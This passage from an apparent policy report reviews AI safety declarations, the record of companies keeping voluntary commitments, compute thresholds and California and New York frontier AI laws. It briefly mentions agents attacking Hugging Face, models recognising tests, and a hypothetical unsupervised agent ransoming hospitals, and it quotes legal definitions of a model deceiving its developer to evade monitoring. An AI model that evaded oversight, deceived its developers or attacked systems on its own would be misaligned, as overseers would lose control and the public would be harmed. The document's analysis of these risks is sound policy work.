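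The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed: France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, and four civil society organisations. Others can still join. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

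The signatories of the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. They promise mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are probably the most valuable of these. With a working alert system, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it in July, though only once OpenAI had noticed what they were doing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the Call lacks teeth. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets each company decide when testing is appropriate.

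Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal does not commit any government to anything, and he cannot require governments to negotiate or accept a treaty.

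### The texts compared

| Text | Signatories | Concrete duties | Deadline | Outside checks | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | None for companies; governments study risks together and make their own policies | None | None | None |
| Bletchley testing statement (Nov 2023) | A smaller group of governments, with leading developers | Cooperate on tests before and after release | None | Testing with governments, on terms still to be agreed | None |
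| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | Framework due by February 2025 | Optional; companies explain what part outsiders play | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals for shared thresholds | The French summit, February 2025 | None | None |
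| Paris summit statement (Feb 2025) | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | None for frontier developers | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration (Feb 2026) | 86 countries and two organisations at publication | None; voluntary initiatives | None | None | None |
| White House accord (Sept 2026) | Six companies and the US president | Internal controls, internal checks, external audit, board oversight | None at first; since 3 December, dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor that the company hires | None |
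| Paris Call (Nov 2026) | Six countries, ten companies, four civil society groups | Shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts, outside testing "where appropriate" | None | Where appropriate | None |
| UN appeal (Nov 2026) | None | Asks states for a global framework | One year | Independent oversight, if states agree to it | Not applicable |

The last column is almost uniform because none of the texts adds anything to the general laws on deception. The column for duties varies much more. Governments agreed in large numbers most easily when the text required least of them, as at New Delhi. The more specific promises came from companies or smaller groups of countries. This pattern is rough because there are so few texts, but we would expect it when every signatory has to consent.

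### How the emphasis changed

In 2023 governments were mostly worried about what future models might do, and they wanted scientists to assess how serious the risks were. The Bletchley signatories wrote of unintended "issues of control". At Paris and New Delhi, governments gave most of their attention to growth and access, and safety became one item among many. By the autumn of 2026 the drafters had real incidents to consider, and the companies at the White House promised to stop their models from hacking other people's computers.

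The kind of promise also changed. At Seoul, the companies accepted that some models might be too dangerous to build and said they would identify that threshold in advance. The accord's four steps include no similar commitment. They concern whether a company's controls work as intended, and a company could have excellent, carefully audited controls around a model it should not have trained. However, the accord calls for an independent auditor, while the Seoul text called only for companies to explain whether outsiders were involved. Someone who cares mostly about verification could reasonably think the 2026 text better, but someone who cares about stopping dangerous models would prefer the Seoul text.

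The expectation that legislation would follow voluntary commitments has also weakened. The companies' White House pledges of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released and, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In 2026 the signatories of the accord wrote only that codification "may make sense" over time, and the president who signed it with them told reporters that the companies had to police themselves.

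## Whether the voluntary commitments have been kept

Companies made the White House pledges in July 2023 and the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Several groups of researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them. The studies measure different things, so the same company can get very different scores (Google gets 77% in one study and 20% in another). Nearly all of the studies depend on what the companies choose to publish.

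### The White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored 16 companies: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, using only material the company itself released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

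The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its individual scores fit the lower figure.) A zero means that a company published too little to earn any points. It may still have had good security and withheld the details because they could help thieves.

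Some of the high scores are also weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-made images and sound, but half the companies made no models that generate these and so had nothing to watermark. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even alongside contradictory behaviour, because the pledges did not define what would be enough. They also could not tell whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same without it.

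### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. A week after the summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not met every part of the promise. This test is strict, since a company fails it whether its framework is incomplete or missing.

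*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve signatories that had published a framework by the end of 2025 and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the twenty signatories appear on neither list. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had still not published one in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have given a framework to the EU's AI Office, as the EU code of practice it signed requires, but the signatories promised at Seoul to publish theirs.

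Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, also scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. The benchmark is what a mature, dangerous industry might be expected to write down, and the Seoul text asked for much less. The scorers also read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document does badly and a careless one with a thorough document does well. (SaferAI had helped to write one of the twelve, by G42, which came third.)

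A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 51%, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything. Companies scored lower partly because the scorers marked down wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, although the Seoul text called for them to say when a risk would become intolerable. But nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

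### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organized it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, without fixed weights. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

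These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, and only a few of the indicators concern promises. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and none of the companies had promised to endorse it. Small changes between editions mean very little. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28, after the institute had added two indicators.

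| Company | White House pledges met, end of 2024 | Safety framework score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
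| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The companies rank in roughly the same order in every column, which suggests that the scores reflect real differences in how seriously each company takes safety. The percentages themselves can't be compared across columns. Google's 77% means that it published some evidence for most of a vague list, while its 20% means that its framework commits it to little by the standards of a nuclear operator.

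None of these studies can show much of what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence up to 3 June. The Hugging Face attack came about five weeks later, and outside investigators needed OpenAI's own records to reconstruct it.

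### Late and missing safety reports

When developers release a model, they usually publish a "model card" or "system card", a document describing the model's abilities and safety test results. The White House signatories promised public reports of this kind, but the pledges set no deadline for publishing them after a release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, saying the release was experimental, and published one about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reason is better, because the company already had more capable models and the original pledges covered only models beyond the existing frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the world at the time and members of the public were already using it, so calling it experimental did not reduce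 whatever risk it posed.

xAI's case is worse. Its framework promised to share evaluation results, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and didn't publish one until August. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains the change publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

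### Access for government testers

Britain's AI Safety Institute struggled to get the early access that developers had reportedly agreed to at Bletchley. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta mainly dealt with the American institute. His complaint about duplicated work was reasonable, but Meta could have raised it before the summit. The Bletchley testing statement was so loose that it is hard to say anyone broke it.

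The government's access to developers' models and information later improved. Wang and colleagues credited only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing non-public information with the government by the end of 2024, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By 2026 five developers had agreed to let the institute's successor test models before release. That summer OpenAI went further and limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model before its public release on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

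No statute required that delay, so it counts in favour of voluntary cooperation. But the request came only weeks after the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models through export controls, and OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm the company. The arrangement also concerned public release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI also said it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

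### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. At level 3, for example, the company had to prevent people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the company would temporarily stop training stronger models if "scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

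Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.
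- **Governments had not acted.** The company had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade other developers and governments to require similar safeguards. Instead, policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the highest levels.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

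In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" as a factor. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". It also adds reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. The public gets more information than before, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop.

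People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it was, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, it explained the change at length, and it made the change before its models reached the higher levels. It says it could instead have kept the promise in form only, by defining the safeguards for those levels so loosely that it was sure to comply. That would have been worse, because fewer people would have noticed. Still, a promise to pause only matters when pausing requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected the sacrifice would soon be too great.

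The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers notes that OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on rivals, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

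### What the promises achieved

No developer had published a safety framework before 2023. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea that year, Anthropic adopted it in September, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. They include most of the leading American developers, which is a good result for a voluntary commitment with no penalty for breaking it.

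The frameworks also seem to have changed how at least one company works. Anthropic says in a post that it built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because its policy made them a condition of releasing stronger models. It switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and Anthropic admits to several failures in the same post.

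California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all now require some form of safety framework, and GovAI describes the companies' voluntary versions as a foundation for those rules. Such a document would have been harder to require if no company had written one. But legislators evidently thought the existing practice needed legal backing, which weakens the case for relying on promises alone.

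Some of the other cooperation is impossible to assess. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and in February 2026 the Forum announced that they had done so. It did not say which companies had shared information or what they had shared.

### Broken promises and vague ones

Outright breaches are fairly rare in this record, and most involve companies outside the leading group. At least six signatories had published no framework by the end of 2025, and xAI released a major model without sharing the results it had promised. The leading companies usually keep to the letter of a loose promise, for example by calling a release experimental, or rewrite a strict one, as Anthropic did with its new policy.

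Vagueness therefore explains much of the apparent compliance. A company can hardly fail to "advance privacy" if the scorer gives credit for any step in that direction. Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on legislation. Each commitment would state a precise goal, specify what evidence would show that a company has met it, and require a public report after six months. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date came closest to this, and it is the one that lets outsiders name the companies that failed.

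Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause even though the original was one of the clearest in the industry, so vagueness does not explain the retreat. However, very few promises have been both clear and hard to keep, so critics who say that voluntary commitments always fail are generalising from a handful of cases. Defenders have even less evidence, because most of the promises that companies kept were easy to keep. The stop rule agreed at Seoul would be a much better test, but if a company decided that its safeguards were inadequate and carried on anyway, outsiders would probably not find out.

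## Which models and which harms a law covers

Companies chose whether to sign the voluntary commitments, but a legislature has to decide in advance whom its law will bind. It has to define which models to regulate and which harms to prevent, in terms that a company can apply to its own plans and a court can check.

### Training compute

Most frontier laws use training compute as the first test of which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26, and South Korea's government chose the same figure in a decree under its AI act. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order has been revoked, but CSIS describes it as still the reference point for most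 state bills. California's pending AB 1 would set a lower threshold.

These totals include more than the first training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning and other material changes. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, and it describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

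Developers can estimate the total with a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about this size. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^26. The table shows which laws would cover each model if its developer offered it in all four places.

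| Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 | $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Below the threshold |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | $1 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Below the threshold |
| 2.4 × 10^26 | $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with lighter duties | Above the threshold |
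| 2.4 × 10^26 | $1 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with full duties | Above the threshold |

The European presumption does not depend on revenue. In California and New York, revenue matters only once a model has passed 10^26, when a developer with more than $500 million a year becomes a "large frontier developer". Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that some duties apply to every frontier developer, so CSIS is not quite right to describe SB 53 as covering only companies above that revenue. The civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers, so the $100 million company in the third row has duties but would not face those penalties for ignoring them.

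The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them for each token, and then only that fraction counts. If the larger model used 300 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^25, the same as the smaller model's, and California's law would not cover it.

### How many models pass each threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is five times California's threshold and fifty times Europe's.

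Using Epoch's data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. An Epoch list that runs only to mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that might be. That list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

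The counts disagree partly because many developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate compute. Epoch then estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators in all the regimes it compared relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

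The EU's threshold is now clearly too low to single out frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is well above it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial motive, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review is one of its priorities for the year. But by April it had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), writing that month in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The text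 in force on 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25.

### Capable models with less training compute

The same threshold can also be too high, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a model with frontier abilities below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let the trained model compute for longer when it answers.

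In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU's compute total includes generating those answers, but apparently not the original training of the large model. California's definition does not mention artificial data. New York's legislators proposed a separate category for distilled models, starting at $5 million of computing costs, but dropped it before the final text. CSIS thinks they probably saw that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would miss.

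Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, is not a loophole in the same way because its compute counts towards the total. But with more of the gains now coming after pre-training, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. GPT-5 illustrates this. Had OpenAI continued its earlier trend, pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations. Instead it took less than for the model before, by an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

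No threshold that *Beyond Training* examined counts run-time computing. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to write each token, so a million tokens spent on one hard problem take about 8 × 10^17. A developer could run thousands of such attempts in parallel and pick the best answer without adding to the total counted toward a legal threshold. A rule that included run-time computing would be hard to write because customers have much of the control over how long a model runs, and the developer cannot know the figure before release.

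### Cost and revenue

Some bills have used financial thresholds alongside compute thresholds or instead of them. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some cheaper fine-tuned versions. New York's bill originally had the same cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final law does not include it.

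A cost test spares universities and small companies, which cannot spend $100 million on one model, but it also misses strong models that cost less to train. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The test also weakens over time, because the same sum buys more training as chips improve. A third problem is that a model's calculated cost depends on such things as whether the developer owns its chips and whether failed experiments count. A pending Michigan bill deals with this last problem by combining a low threshold of $5 million per model with a threshold of $100 million for spending on all the developer's models over a year.

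A revenue threshold is meant to put the heavier duties on companies that can afford them, but a developer's revenue reveals almost nothing about its model. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large group can't escape the duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers stays below the threshold, however dangerous its model is. The duties also apply later to a fast-growing company, because the threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. As AI companies' sales grow, a fixed threshold will cover more of them.

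### Tested capability and designation

Regulating models according to what they can do would be more direct, and this is formally the European test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception.

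A capability test can cover a small model that is dangerous and exempt a large one that isn't. This approach needn't go out of date when training methods change, although individual tests do as models master them or their questions leak into training data. The main problem is that developers get most of the results after training, so they can't use them to decide beforehand whether to take precautions during training. It is also doubtful that the tests are good enough to find dangerous abilities when some models can recognise that they are being tested. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest a sensible way to combine these tests with training compute when deciding who may use which models. Compute sets a minimum level of control, and tests for dangerous abilities count most in deciding which models go into the top tier.

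A law can also let an authority name the models it covers. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, under the European Commission's *Article 52*.

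Designation can adapt to almost any technical change, but only if the authority notices it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raised the problem of an under-resourced Commission, and the Commission's 2026 plans list further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside. Designation is also the least predictable method for developers. American legislators have been wary of it. According to the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes annually, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but it probably cannot change the thresholds because they are in the statute.

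### Newsom's objection to size-based rules

Newsom gave the best-known argument against size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security" about how well the law controlled AI, and that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so.

Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so a specialised tool for designing proteins or viruses would fall below every threshold discussed here. SB 53 would not cover such a tool at any size, because it applies only to models "designed for generality of output". In the law's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

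Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only selects which models to examine more closely. A general-purpose model far larger than any before it may have abilities nobody has seen, which is a reason to examine it first even if some small models are also dangerous. A law that covered every model with a conceivable risk would also burden thousands of harmless projects. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds are simple and can be applied before training, but they are hard for outsiders to verify.

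Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10^26 threshold and an added revenue test, which made its full duties narrower in scope than SB 1047's. SB 53 required much less of developers, so signing it did not necessarily contradict his veto, but it suggests that he did not reject SB 1047 over the size threshold alone. His objection is a strong reason to let regulators designate additional models, as the EU does, and to write a separate law for biological tools, but a weak reason to exempt the largest models.

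### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

California and New York define catastrophic risk in identical terms. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
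- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude harm from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage either.

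The European definition of systemic risk has no such numbers. It covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The EU has a separate list of "serious incidents" that developers must report. By CSIS's account, these include killing or gravely harming even one person, irreversibly disrupting critical infrastructure, major cybersecurity breaches, infringements of fundamental rights, and severe damage to property or nature. The EU code of practice also has developers consider large-scale manipulation, so a model that swayed an election without injuring anyone could be a systemic risk in Europe, though it would not be a catastrophic risk in California.

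### A borderline case

Suppose an AI agent, with no human supervising it, locks the computers of a group of hospitals and demands a ransom. Forty patients die or suffer serious injury because their treatment comes too late, and property damage reaches $300 million. The deaths alone make this a serious incident on the European list. The harm falls below both the casualty and property damage thresholds in California and New York.

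That does not quite settle the American answer, because the definition covers the risk as well as the result. If the developer could have foreseen that the same agent might attack a larger group of hospitals and injure 60 people, the risk was catastrophic even though the actual attack was not. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, so a lawyer would likewise have to argue about what those agents could foreseeably have done.

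If the agent injured 60 people in ten attacks over a month, the case would depend on whether the attacks were a "single incident", a term neither statute defines. If a criminal had directed the agent at every step, the attack would probably fall outside the American definition however many people died, because it involved no listed weapon, a human was in charge, and the model followed its user's instructions. This gap is surprising, given that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. The European list applies whether or not a human directed the model, but it also covers many events that have little to do with a model being at the frontier. Its test of "significant" effects on society also leaves much more room for argument than a count of casualties.

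## Laws that require disclosure: California and New York

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words and try to reduce it in the same way. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state chooses the subjects the framework must cover, and the company chooses what to promise on each. A company that promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test, but one that promises only a brief internal review probably complies by carrying it out.

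### "Trust but verify"

The approach came out of the argument over SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed that bill, a working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with "trust but verify" as its guiding principle. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel summarises the checks the group had in mind. Developers might have to publish the results of their internal red-teaming, and the state could keep a public register of AI incidents, like the registers for aviation and medicines. Outsiders would test the models, and the law would protect employees who reported problems.

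*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains how disclosure laws are meant to help with the evidence dilemma. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions. In return, they disclose what they find, and legislators can use that evidence to write better laws later. One contributor has since taken a job at the state office that receives incident reports, another is now at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

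### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the whole statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. Six of them concern the models themselves:

- how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
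- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight.

The other four subjects are more administrative: the use of recognised standards, updates to the framework, the response to incidents, and internal governance. The company must describe how it "approaches" every subject, so it has to write something about outside assessors, but the act doesn't clearly oblige it to hire any.

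California law requires the company to review its framework every year. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Before the law required this explanation, the Seoul signatories had promised to give one, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes did not.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this is a basic fact sheet listing details such as the release date, intended uses and languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card is enough if it contains all this. A three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now violate the act if the model were above the compute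 threshold. Calling the release "experimental" probably wouldn't avoid a violation, because the act exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

California requires less public disclosure about models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that coordinates the state's disaster response. The summary remains confidential. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

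Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to OES. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

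The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and the Assembly's analysis shows that legislators added this requirement to some of them during the bill's passage. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt.

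The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, the state need not show that the statement was likely to mislead a consumer. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full versions for five years.

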